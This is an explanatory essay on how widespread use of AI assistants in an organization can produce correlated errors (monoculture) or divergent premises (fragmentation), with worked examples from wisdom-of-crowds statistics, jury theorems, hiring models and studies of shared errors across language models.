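# Fragmentation and monoculture when everyone in an organization uses AI assistants

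## Group judgment and the two ways AI assistants could harm it

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that people direct in ordinary language to answer questions, search files, draft documents or write code. Companies buy assistants mainly to make individual employees faster and better at their jobs. But an organization also depends on how its members' judgments combine. There are two opposite ways an assistant could improve each person's work a little and still make the group's decisions worse.

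Suppose ten colleagues at a medical device company have to say on Monday whether a new product will launch on 1 June. Over the weekend, each privately asks an AI assistant. All ten assistants run on the same model, which underestimates how long regulators take to approve devices of this kind. On Monday, all ten colleagues say yes. Their manager is more confident than she should be, because she treats their answers as ten independent opinions when they all came from one model.

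In a second version of the story, the model gets the approval times right, but each assistant draws on months of conversations with its user. The engineer's assistant interprets "launch" as the day the software is finished, the salesperson's as the day twelve countries have stock, and the lawyer's as the day of the first approval. Everyone says yes again, and some of them are right about the question they had in mind. Because nobody disagrees, nobody asks what the others were assuming, and the company doesn't discover the mismatch until June.

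Groups failed to compare premises long before they had AI. In *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026), members of a distributed team describe times when everyone believed they shared an objective but understood its priorities, success criteria or next steps differently. They also say that AI agents could make this worse, because the agents produced more code and analysis than any one person understood and had no shared understanding of the team's intent to check it against. These are first-hand accounts, so they show that team members experience the problem but give little evidence of how common it is.

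### Combining, discussing and dividing

A group's average guess can be much better than the individual guesses that go into it. This finding, known as the "wisdom of crowds", is part of the reason for asking ten people instead of one. The standard example comes from the statistician Francis Galton, who in 1907 published the results of a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) used Galton's papers to correct several slips in the published figures. In the corrected figures, the mean of the 787 usable guesses was 1,197 pounds, exactly the ox's weight, and the median was 1,208. The middle half of the guesses ran from 1,162 to 1,236 pounds.

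One ox is weak evidence, and *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) argues that much of the case for crowds rests on similar anecdotes. Some of the effect is just arithmetic. If the truth lies above the median, the median is closer to it than every guess below the median, so it must beat about half the crowd regardless of what the crowd knows. The larger gain comes from errors that cancel. If one visitor guesses 60 pounds too high and another guesses 60 pounds too low, the average of their guesses is correct.

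Averaging does not cancel errors that everyone shares. Suppose a respected butcher had told the people queuing at Plymouth that the ox would weigh 1,297 pounds, 100 too many, and each visitor had moved halfway from their own guess to his. The mean would have been 1,247, or 50 pounds too high. Yet the typical individual error (the root mean square, which gives big misses extra weight) would have fallen slightly, from about 62 pounds to about 59, because the tip would have made the wildest guesses less extreme. The guesses would also have been half as far apart, making the crowd look more certain. Individual guesses would therefore have improved a little while the crowd's answer got much worse. An assistant that ten colleagues consult could have the same effect as the butcher, and statisticians have formulas for how much accuracy a group loses as its members' errors become correlated.

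James Surowiecki, the journalist whose 2004 book popularized the phrase "the wisdom of crowds", set out four conditions for a wise crowd. Its members should have diverse information or interpretations, judge independently of one another, and be able to draw on local knowledge, which Surowiecki calls decentralization. There should also be a way to combine their judgments into one. A shared assistant threatens diversity and independence most. Assistants that differ from user to user might protect both, but they can make judgments harder to combine, because averaging ten people's answers makes little sense if each person has answered a different question.

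Even when everyone answers the same question, their combined judgments can be inconsistent, and a manager who counts only the final answers won't notice. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives the example of three experts who forecast a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's figures multiply correctly, but the medians don't. The median forecasts are 106,000 euros, 26 million workers and 2,900 billion euros, but 106,000 times 26 million is only 2,756 billion, so the panel's conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. Yes-or-no questions have the same problem. Most of the launch team could believe that the supplier will deliver on time, and most could believe that timely delivery is enough to launch, while most still expect the launch to slip.

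Groups also discuss a question before counting judgments, and members' judgments change as they exchange facts and reasons. Discussion works only if members contribute different ones. This matters most in what psychologists call hidden profiles, where members can identify the best choice only by pooling facts that each of them holds alone. Members also need enough common ground to understand each other's facts.

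Most of an organization's work, however, is divided among people. An engineer with a question about regulatory approval asks the lawyer rather than averaging her own view with the lawyer's, so she has to know whom to ask. *Hivemind* (2026) draws on the psychologist Daniel Wegner, who in 1987 named a group's shared awareness of who knows what "transactive memory". Assistants may weaken that awareness. A participant in the survey behind *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026), a study of software teams, remarked that people are now more likely to consult AI, and the study warns that undocumented knowledge could collect in private AI histories that the team can't access. Correlated errors matter less in divided work because only one person makes each estimate, and the danger is instead that the separate parts of the work don't fit together.

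### The layers of a workplace assistant

A workplace assistant has several layers, though people speak of "the same assistant" or "my assistant" as if it were one thing. Some layers push a group toward monoculture and others toward fragmentation.

| Layer | What it contains | Who shares it | Likely effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The trained AI model underneath | Usually every user of the product | More alike |
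| Company instructions | Standing directions from an administrator, for example on tone or priorities | The organization or a unit of it | More alike |
| Company documents | Files and databases that the assistant can search | People with the same access rights | Alike within a department, different between departments |
| User memory | One person's preferences, projects and past conversations | Nobody else | More different |
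| Shared memory | Notes that one assistant keeps for a whole team | The team | Alike within a team, different between teams |

The answer also depends on the user's question. Ten people who ask about the launch in different ways will get somewhat different answers even if every layer is identical. This will happen even if they all ask in the same way, because models generate text partly at random.

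Differences in the upper layers do not correct errors in the base model. User memory affects what an answer emphasizes and assumes, but it cannot correct a base model's error about regulators unless the user happens to have mentioned the right fact. The two failures in the launch story can therefore happen together, because colleagues may get answers that make different assumptions but contain the same mistake.

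The layers also overlap. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) describes how memory carries decisions, preferences and context from one session to the next, but an organization can also log a worker's corrections and use them to improve a resource that everyone shares. One person's good or bad habits may then spread to the whole company.

Personalization, which means changing an assistant's answers to suit one user, has clear appeal for that user. *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025) describes an experiment in which 331 people were randomly assigned a personalized, partly personalized or generic assistant and developed a marketing plan for a fictional startup. The personalized assistant led to significantly better plans. The paper leaves open whether personalization would make different people's plans more or less alike, which may depend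 on how it structures common ground. The experiment tested how an assistant affects one person's work, and a company with ten good marketing plans may still have trouble if the plans assume different customers.

### Private assistants and Claude Tag

Most assistants so far have been private. One person opens a chat, and colleagues don't see the question, the answer, or the stored memory that shaped the answer. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Cat Wu, a head of product at Anthropic, which makes Claude, called the company's chat and coding products "very single-player". Wu was explaining how Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, differed from them.

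Claude Tag works inside Slack, a workplace messaging service. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), each channel has one Claude that works with everyone there, and anyone can see what it is working on and continue where the last person stopped. The product's documentation gives an example close to the launch story. Jordan asks in a channel of 19 members what remains open before a launch. Claude reads 14 threads and checks them against the launch plan. Sam, a colleague, tells it to include vendor quotes too. Claude then reports eight items closed and three open, with the venue contract waiting on the legal department.

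If the engineer, the salesperson and the lawyer had asked their question in such a channel, they would probably have noticed that they meant different things by "launch". Any of them could have objected to the answer in front of the others. But if Claude misses a fifteenth thread, 19 people read the same incomplete summary.

Shared memory also has limits. Claude keeps separate notes for each channel, and anyone in a channel can correct or remove them. Claude can use notes on company-wide matters in every channel, but it saves these only from public channels. Notes from a private channel stay there. Administrators can keep a Claude that works for sales from passing memories to one that works for engineering. There are good confidentiality reasons for these limits, but they mean that gaps in common information now fall between teams instead of between individuals. Employees can also still use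 Claude privately through direct messages, which run on their own accounts and connections.

Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) explains that since August, Claude has used the wider conversation, its memory and its standing instructions to decide when to contribute without being asked. An unprompted note that the venue contract is stuck gives everyone the same useful fact. An unprompted forecast that the launch will be on time could influence people who have not yet formed their own view. Anthropic's launch announcement reports that an internal version creates 65% of its product team's code, which shows heavy use, but it does not measure the effect on group decisions.

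### Monoculture, fragmentation and bubbles

*Monoculture* means that many people or decisions rely on the same model, or on models that fail in the same ways. *Homogenization* means that people's outputs or opinions become more similar. Monoculture often leads to homogenization, but either can occur without the other. Ten reports written in different styles may all contain the same mistake from one model, and a strict house style can make reports look alike in a company that doesn't use AI.

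*Fragmentation* is a loss of common information and premises among members of an organization. *Organizing Intelligence* (Gonzalez, 2026), a research primer from Google DeepMind, links both fragmentation and monoculture to how a company adopts AI agents. Employees adopting agents separately risks fragmenting data governance, while a system chosen by leadership often ties the firm to a single base model and may cause "a collapse of diverse thinking". Data governance is narrower than shared premises, but the tension is much the same.

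A person is in a *belief bubble* when their sources mostly repeat the views they already hold. Fragmentation, by contrast, is a relation between people, so ten colleagues in the same bubble are not fragmented.

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen defines an epistemic bubble as a network that leaves out relevant voices, perhaps by accident, and an echo chamber as one whose members have learned to distrust outside voices. Someone in a bubble can often escape by hearing what they missed, but someone in an echo chamber already has a reason to dismiss it, and exposure may even harden their view. An engineer whose assistant never brings up the lawyer's concerns is in a bubble, and one conversation with the lawyer might end it. She would be in an echo chamber only if she had come to think the lawyer's word was worthless. If Nguyen is right that bubbles are fragile,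 much of the harm from a private assistant would come from the conversations it replaces.

Nguyen's account also covers the colleagues who all agree. Agreement should raise our confidence only when it adds evidence, and Nguyen illustrates this with Wittgenstein's example of a reader who goes through a stack of identical newspapers and believes the headline more with each copy. Ten answers from one base model can add almost as little as ten copies of one newspaper. Nguyen, drawing on the philosophers David Coady and Jennifer Lackey, notes that agreement between people who rely on one source can still raise our confidence if they had good reasons for choosing it. If the ten colleagues had each tested the assistant against past launches, their agreement would be some evidence that the assistant is reliable, but it would not amount to ten separate forecasts.

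### How many members use AI

All this assumes that everyone in the organization uses an assistant, which is not yet true in most American workplaces. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page, 53% of US employees in August 2026 used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% every day. A year earlier, 45% used it at least a few times a year and 10% used it every day (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*). A different survey, reported in *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), similarly found that 45% of workers use AI for their work at least once a month.

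By Gallup's averages, a team of ten would have about five members who use AI at all, three who use it weekly and one or two who use it daily. But use varies widely by industry. Daily use reaches 44% in technology and 29% in finance, and is between 8% and 17% in seven of the ten industries that Gallup tracks. A team in which every member uses AI is therefore a limiting case, which some technology teams may already have reached and most other teams are approaching.

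Gallup also found that a majority of frequent AI users report no change in collaboration since they began using it (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). That is mildly reassuring about the lost conversations, but such answers would not reveal either failure in the launch story, because the colleagues still met on Monday as usual.

Colleagues may not share a base model either. Gallup found that 49% of employees said their organization had integrated AI, while 53% use it, so at least some must be using tools they do not think of as their employer's. Those tools may run on different models, which would weaken the monoculture and leave colleagues with even less in common. Employees who do not use AI can offer a judgment that no model has influenced, as long as they form it before reading documents their colleagues wrote with an assistant.

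## How shared errors affect a group's accuracy

The butcher at Plymouth would have made the typical visitor's guess slightly better and the crowd's answer much worse. A theorem by the social scientist Scott Page shows how both can happen at once. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, state it in words that amount to this:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

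Collective error is the squared distance between the group's average guess and the truth. Average individual error is the average squared distance between each member's guess and the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance between each member's guess and the group's average guess.

At Plymouth the crowd's average was exactly right, so its collective error was zero, and individual error and diversity were both about 62 squared, or 3,844. The butcher's tip would have halved the distances between guesses, cutting diversity to a quarter, or 961, but it would have reduced individual error only to 3,461. The difference of 2,500 is the crowd's new collective error, the square of its 50-pound miss.

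Adding diversity can make a crowd less accurate. The theorem is sometimes taken as a reason to add diversity of any kind, but it is an identity that holds for any set of numbers, including bad guesses. A visitor who guessed 5,000 pounds would have increased the crowd's diversity, but would have increased its average individual error by even more. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) therefore defines the diversity that matters as weakly correlated errors rather than spread among the estimates.

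### Averages

Correlation has a price that one can calculate. Suppose a group answers many questions of the same kind. Let *v* be the average squared error of one member, *n* the number of members and ρ the correlation between two members' errors. If every member has the same *v* and every pair has the same ρ, the average squared error of the group's mean answer is

v(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The group's error is the sum of its members' errors divided by *n*. Squaring the sum produces *n* terms that are one member's error squared, each averaging *v*, and n(n − 1) terms that are the product of two different members' errors, each averaging ρv. Adding these up and dividing by *n* squared gives the formula. When ρ is 0, the group's average squared error is v/n, so ten people have a tenth of one person's squared error. When ρ is 1, it is *v*, so ten people are no more accurate than one. For values in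 between, it never falls below ρv, however many people join.

An assistant that always underestimates approval times pushes everyone's estimates down on every question. The formula covers this case too, provided that *v* and ρ are calculated from each estimate's full distance from the truth, so that the constant bias counts as part of the shared error.

Dividing *v* by the group's error gives the effective number of judges:

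n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between people's errors (ρ) is 0.2, the average of ten people's judgments is as accurate as the average of 3.6 independent people who are individually just as accurate. If ρ is 0.8, the equivalent number is 1.2. However many people are added, it stays below 5 in the first case and 1.25 in the second.

Suppose ten colleagues each forecast a launch date. Without an assistant, each typically misses by ten weeks, a squared error we set to 1. They read the same industry news and attend the same meetings, so their errors have a correlation of 0.2, and the squared error of their average is 0.28. If they all start using an assistant that halves their individual squared error to 0.5 but raises the correlation to 0.8, the squared error of their average rises to 0.41.

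Within weeks, each person's typical error has dropped from 10 to 7.1, but the typical error of the group's average forecast has risen from 5.3 to 6.4. If surveyed, all ten could correctly say that the assistant had made them better forecasters, and comparing each employee's record before and after would confirm it. The group's loss of accuracy would show up only in a comparison of its average forecasts before and after.

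With a correlation of 0.8, the group's error is 0.82 times the individual error, so the group matches its unaided error of 0.28 only if *v* falls to about 0.34. To break even, the assistant would have to cut individual squared error by about two thirds instead of half. The table shows how this threshold changes with the correlation.

| Correlation with the assistant (ρ) | Effective number of judges among ten | Individual error (v) at which the group matches ten unaided people |
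|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.80 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.28 |

If the correlation between people's errors were 0.5, the assistant in the example would leave the group's accuracy almost unchanged, even though it halves each person's error.

The assistant's effect on accuracy also depends on group size. With the same figures (1 and 0.2 without the assistant, 0.5 and 0.8 with it), three people who average their forecasts have a slightly lower error with the assistant (0.43) than without it (0.47), while four people have a slightly higher error with it. When work is divided and the company acts on one person's forecast, it gets the full benefit of the assistant.

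The figures 0.5 and 0.8 are assumptions, chosen to show that the reversal can occur under ordinary conditions. The real correlation depends on how similar the underlying models' errors are, which researchers have measured, and on how much weight each person gives the assistant.

### Votes

Groups usually vote on yes-or-no questions. The French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published the classic result on such votes in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that he assumed every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its probability of being right approaches certainty.

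If five people each independently have a 70% chance of being right, the chance that exactly three are right is 31%, exactly four 36% and all five 17%, so the majority is right 84% of the time. If all five instead copy the answer of an assistant that is right 80% of the time, each person's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but the group's falls from 84% to 80% because all five votes are always the same. A larger group needs a better assistant to avoid this loss, since a majority of eleven unaided people would be right 92% of the time.

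The group also loses disagreement as a warning sign. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that agreement between decision makers can indicate a correct answer as long as individuals do better than chance, but the strength of this evidence depends on how independent they are. The five unaided people are right almost 99% of the time when they are unanimous, while the five who copy are always unanimous and are right 80% of the time.

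Two people who vote in secret and never speak can still have correlated votes because something influenced both of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and even a hot or noisy room as examples. A shared AI assistant is another such common cause. One response is to treat votes as independent once the common causes are held fixed. That is often reasonable, but when a common cause is misleading, as it sometimes is, the typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Adding voters then makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

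Few people copy an assistant outright, so a milder case is more realistic. Suppose each colleague is right 90% of the time when the assistant is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, each person is right 78% of the time, compared with 70% unaided. A majority of five is right 83% of the time, about the same as without the assistant. But a majority of eleven is right only 82% of the time, ten points below eleven unaided people. Still larger groups fall towards 80%, the assistant's own accuracy, instead of continuing to improve as Condorcet's theorem predicts for independent voters.

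Ladha (1991), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*, dropped the theorem's assumption that votes are independent. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, summarize the result as showing that additional voters add less than Condorcet's theorem predicts. The effect depends on exactly how the votes are correlated. Kaniovski (2008) proves that in one model of equally competent jurors, positive correlation makes the jury less accurate, and adding jurors can reduce accuracy up to a certain jury size and improve it beyond that. A second theorem in the same paper describes voting patterns in which correlation has no effect. A single correlation figure is therefore a useful guide to a group's votes but doesn't determine how accurate its majority is.

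### Choosing from the same pool

Organizations also make several choices from one pool, such as a pool of job applicants, and care about the total quality of their choices. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study two firms, each hiring one person. Each firm can have its own human evaluators rank the candidates or buy an algorithmic ranking. The algorithm is more accurate, but if both firms buy its ranking, they get the same one, whereas the human rankings are independent. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

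A small example in the same set-up shows how sharing a more accurate algorithm can make two firms less likely to hire the best applicant. Suppose one of a hundred applicants is outstanding and the other ninety-nine are interchangeable. A firm's own recruiters rank the outstanding applicant first 50% of the time and otherwise at a random lower position. The algorithm ranks that applicant first 70% of the time. If both firms use recruiters, one of them hires the outstanding applicant about 75% of the time, because the second firm may spot the person the first one missed. If both use the algorithm, the figure is only about 70%, because they rely on the same ranking and make the same mistakes.

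Yet each firm does better by buying the algorithm, whatever its rival does. If the rival uses recruiters, buying the algorithm raises a firm's chance of getting the star from 37.5% to 52.5%. If the rival uses the algorithm, it raises the chance from 32.5% to 35%. So both firms buy it, and each has a 35% chance instead of the 37.5% it would have if both used recruiters.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt even though total quality would be higher if both had stayed with humans. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can slow down every driver. The proof needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second choice. Second, a firm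 that hires second must do better when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking, since a more accurate one is more likely to have already taken the best person.

The first condition applies inside a single company. A committee may have ranked the candidates, hired its first choice and have another place to fill. If the condition holds, it should meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates afresh rather than take the second name on the list. The harm Kleinberg and Raghavan describe occurs under ordinary conditions, while the algorithm is working as advertised. It doesn't depend on an unusual event that breaks the algorithm, which is how people often imagine the dangers of a monoculture.

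*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows how large the loss can be in a broader model with any number of firms and any number of shared or private sources of advice. The price of anarchy is the best achievable total quality divided by the total quality in the worst stable outcome, where no firm wants to change its source. The paper proves that this ratio is at most 2 and that no lower general bound is possible. Firms that choose selfishly therefore get at least half of the best total.

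The proof compares the stable outcome with the best one and divides the people hired in the best outcome into two groups. The first group is people whom firms moving earlier in the stable outcome would already have taken. The second is people who are still available when a firm's turn comes. If the first group makes up at least half of the total value, the stable outcome contains that half as well. Otherwise the second group makes up at least half, and a firm could get someone as good by switching sources. Since no firm wants to switch, the stable outcome must already be worth that much.

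Kleinberg and colleagues consider this bound reassuring, and it does answer fears of total collapse. But losing half the value of its hires would still hurt a company, and the bound covers the worst case, not the typical loss. In the example with the star, the best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other its recruiters. Together they find the star 85% of the time, compared with 70% when both rely on the algorithm, so the ratio is about 1.2. Two departments of one company could simply agree to that arrangement, while two rivals would struggle to.

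The bound also assumes that, for any two candidates, a ranking is at least as likely to put them in the right order as in the wrong one. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the bound weakens gradually as sources violate this assumption, and that the loss can be arbitrarily large if nothing limits the violations. An assistant that consistently underrates people from a certain background or misjudges regulators violates the assumption in the cases where shared error is most worrying.

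### Influence from colleagues and from a central source

An AI assistant is one of several things that make colleagues' judgments converge. Another is hearing each other's opinions, and experiments on that influence give mixed results.

Lorenz and colleagues recruited 144 students in Zurich and put them in separate cubicles, in sessions of twelve. The students gave five estimates for each factual question, such as how many murders were registered in Switzerland in 2006. Between rounds, depending on the question, they saw either nothing about the others' answers, the group's average, or everyone's full series of estimates. They were paid for accurate answers but not for conforming.

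After the students saw other people's estimates, their own moved closer together, but the group's collective error did not improve significantly. The truth ended up nearer the edge of the range of answers, so an official who consulted the group would have been less likely to find the right figure near the middle. The students also became more confident, though the group as a whole had little reason to be.

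Collective error fell slightly, although the paper's title suggests that the groups became less accurate. Because diversity fell sharply, Page's theorem implies that average individual error fell too. (The calculations use logarithms because the raw estimates were very lopsided.) However, people gave a narrower range of answers and judged their own knowledge less accurately. Both problems matter to an organization because a manager often judges the risk of a plan by how much her advisers disagree.

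*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) describes an experiment in which people were randomly assigned to a decentralized network, a centralized network or a control group without social influence. In the decentralized networks, everybody had the same number of contacts, and the group's average became more accurate as people saw each other's answers. People whose first estimates were good tended to revise them less, so they pulled the average towards the truth. In the centralized networks, the most connected people dominated, and the group's average was as likely to get worse as better. A later experiment with financial forecasts did not find the same gain from decentralized networks, so the gain can't be relied on.

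According to Becker and colleagues, influence is dangerous when it runs through a central source, but colleagues talking as equals may be fine. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) calls the centralized case the "wisdom of the few", because the effect depends only on how accurate the central people are. But a central source can help. *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) proves that influence improves a group when the more accurate members have relatively more of it, and harms the group when they have less. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of centralization depends on how the first estimates are distributed. When a few people guess far too high and raise the average,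 relying on a few central members can bring the group closer to the truth.

An assistant that everyone consults is much like the central person in these experiments. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI-assisted forecasting as a new form of social influence, in which many individuals privately consult "a single, authoritative, always-available source". In some respects the assistant is more worrying than a central colleague. People usually know that they have all spoken to the same colleague and can discount their agreement accordingly, but they may not know that they have all asked the same model. A central colleague also hears from the others and may change her mind, while a private assistant has no access to the others' views.

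Other differences point the opposite way. The central person in a randomly assigned network is, on average, no better informed than anyone else. An assistant may know far more about the question than most of its users, and centralized influence helps under that condition. It also gives different users somewhat different answers, so it is closer to a set of strongly correlated advisers than to a single adviser. And if the company's best forecasters revise their views less after consulting it, the average will still reflect their knowledge, much as it did in the equal networks.

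### When shared errors help

The discussion so far applies to groups that average their judgments, vote or pick from a pool. Beaumaster and Schrater show that shared errors can be good or bad depending on how the group turns its judgments into a result.

Their basic example has two beliefs, each right 80% of the time. In one kind of task, the team fails only if both beliefs are wrong, as when two reviewers check a contract and either could catch the mistake. The team fails 4% of the time if the errors are independent and 20% of the time if they are fully shared. In the other kind of task, the team fails if either belief is wrong, as when two parts of a product each depend on a correct reading of the same regulation. Here the team fails 36% of the time with independent errors and 20% of the time with fully shared errors.

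| Chance of each outcome | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 80% |
| Exactly one wrong | 32% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 20% |

Sharing errors removes the cases in which exactly one of two beliefs is wrong. In half of those cases both beliefs become wrong, and in the other half both become right. This helps the team if a single mistake would have made it fail, and hurts it otherwise. The difference is larger with ten people who are each right 80% of the time. If any one error ruins the result, they fail 89% of the time when their errors are independent and 20% of the time when they share every error. If one correct person is enough, they almost never fail when their errors are independent, but still fail 20% of the time when they share every error.

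Beaumaster and Schrater distinguish between errors whose damage overlaps and errors whose damage compounds. Damage overlaps when a second error does less harm because the first has already done damage, and compounds when a second error does more harm because it removes the backup. They prove that positively associated errors help, or at least do no harm, when damage overlaps, and that they hurt, or at least do no good, when it compounds. Accuracy is 80% throughout the example, so nobody could tell from accuracy alone whether sharing errors will help or hurt. Their second theorem generalizes this. If wrong beliefs interact, and acting on them all would hurt while acting on correct ones would help, no rule based only on accuracy gives the right decision about every system.

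The accuracy a team needs depends on how much harm mistakes do relative to the benefit of being right. If acting on a correct belief gains 1 and acting on a wrong one loses 3, acting is worthwhile only above 75% accuracy. If a wrong action loses only 1, the threshold falls to 50%.

Beaumaster and Schrater tested these ideas on AI systems that have to infer something hidden about their teammates. One test used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Four players each followed one of two hint conventions, and the others had to work out which. When the researchers made every player share the same belief about a teammate, the team lost between 0.17 and 0.35 of the benefit it could have gained, in all 16 versions that allowed at least two lives. The players lost 28–36% more of the critical cards, because no one was left who had inferred the teammate's convention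 correctly. With five lives, the accuracy at which acting on beliefs began to help the team rose from 62% to 73%.

One of Beaumaster and Schrater's predictions failed. They expected shared errors to help in games with only one life, where a single misreading can end the game, but the two effects cancelled out. Real tasks often mix both kinds of damage, and it isn't always possible to tell from a task's structure whether shared errors will help.

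They also measured how far copies of one language model share their errors. Five models (four versions of Claude and GPT-5.4-mini) read transcripts of the opening rounds of 250 games and judged each player's convention. Three copies of the same model served as three observers. Where the models had some evidence, the individual error rate fell from 32% for GPT-5.4-mini to 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. The chance that all three copies were wrong about the same teammate fell much less, from 16% to 9%. If the errors had been independent, this chance would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%.

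Opus 5.5 made fewer errors than GPT-5.4-mini, but most of its errors were shared by all its copies. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a teammate, the other three did too 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. Beaumaster and Schrater's measure counts how many independent observers would all fail as rarely as the copies do. By this measure, three copies of GPT-5.4-mini were worth 1.64 independent observers, and three copies of Opus 5.5 were worth 1.11. These figures aren't interchangeable with the effective number for averages given earlier. More thinking time made no difference. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens, and its three copies were worth 1.10 observers.

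Most of the overlap in errors arose because some teammates were hard for any model to read. The rest was specific to each model and grew as the models became more accurate. Four different Claude models were all wrong somewhat less often than copies of Opus 5.5, although they were individually less accurate. The results come from a card game and one family of prompts, and the observers were copies of models rather than employees who had consulted them. They therefore cover the answers models give, but not how employees use those answers.

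As a remedy, Beaumaster and Schrater propose a test they call the Blind-Spot Gate. It uses simulations to estimate how much harm each wrong belief does, and whether two wrong beliefs together do more or less harm than the sum of their separate harms. It then combines these estimates with measurements of how often errors occur together. They compared the gate with an accuracy threshold on 57 language-model cases, across 20 random splits of the data. The threshold approved an average of 3.2 clearly harmful deployments per split, and the gate approved none. But the gate also rejected about nine deployments per split that looked beneficial. Few companies could simulate a launch meeting well enough to run such a test, but they can usually work out whether one person's mistake would ruin a project or one person's objection would save it.

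Beaumaster and Schrater reanalyzed the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. Three forecasters were all wrong on a question 2.7 times as often as independent forecasters of the same accuracy would have been. Even the most accurate tenth were wrong together on 2.95% of questions, compared with the 0.15% expected if their errors were independent. Human crowds shared substantial errors before AI assistants, so the error correlation in an assisted team should be compared with a baseline well above zero.

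The tournament also allows a rough comparison between sharing a method and sharing information. After accounting for question difficulty and individual accuracy, forecasters with the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than forecasters with different training, but teammates, who could see each other's forecasts, were more likely to be. Among 1,894 forecasters in 281 teams, pairs of teammates were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams, and groups of three 1.21 times as often. People may not have joined teams at random, so the teams could have differed in other ways. If the pattern is causal, it matters whether employees use an assistant to learn how to approach a forecast or to get the forecast itself, since getting the forecast is much closer to seeing a teammate's answer.

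## Whether AI models make the same mistakes and whether users repeat them

In the forecasting example, an assistant made each of ten colleagues more accurate but made their average forecast worse. Whether this happens with real assistants depends partly on how often different models make the same mistakes, since colleagues don't always use the same product. It also depends on how closely people follow an assistant's answer when it is wrong.

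A simple calculation shows how these combine. Suppose each colleague gives the assistant's forecast a reliance weight of w and their own a weight of 1 − w. Suppose also that the assistant and each colleague have a squared error of 1 on their own, and that the assistant's errors are unrelated to the colleagues'. The squared error of one colleague's final forecast is then (1 − w)² + w². When ten colleagues average their final forecasts, the first term shrinks to 0.28(1 − w)², because the unaided team's squared error was 0.28. The second term stays at w² if they all use one model, but shrinks to 0.46w² if each uses a different model and the models' errors have a correlation of 0.4.

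| Reliance weight (w) | One person's squared error | Team of ten, one shared model | Team of ten, ten different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

Each person does best by giving the assistant a weight of 0.5. A team that shares one model does best if everyone uses a weight of about 0.22, and above 0.44 it would be better off without the assistant. So an employee who learns from experience how much to trust the assistant will end up trusting it too much for the team's good. If the team uses ten models that really differ, a weight of 0.5 is close to the best for the team too.

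### How often different models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

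This measure shows what happens when two models are both wrong, not how often that occurs. It is still relevant to the launch meeting, because if the assistants had given the colleagues different wrong dates, the colleagues would have disagreed and somebody would have asked why.

Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, but only by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. On Helm, accuracy made a larger difference. According to the regression, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between them.

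They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate a labor market. Each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model rated highest. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each firm had chosen applicants by lottery. All the firms were filling the same job, so some of those applicants were probably unsuitable.

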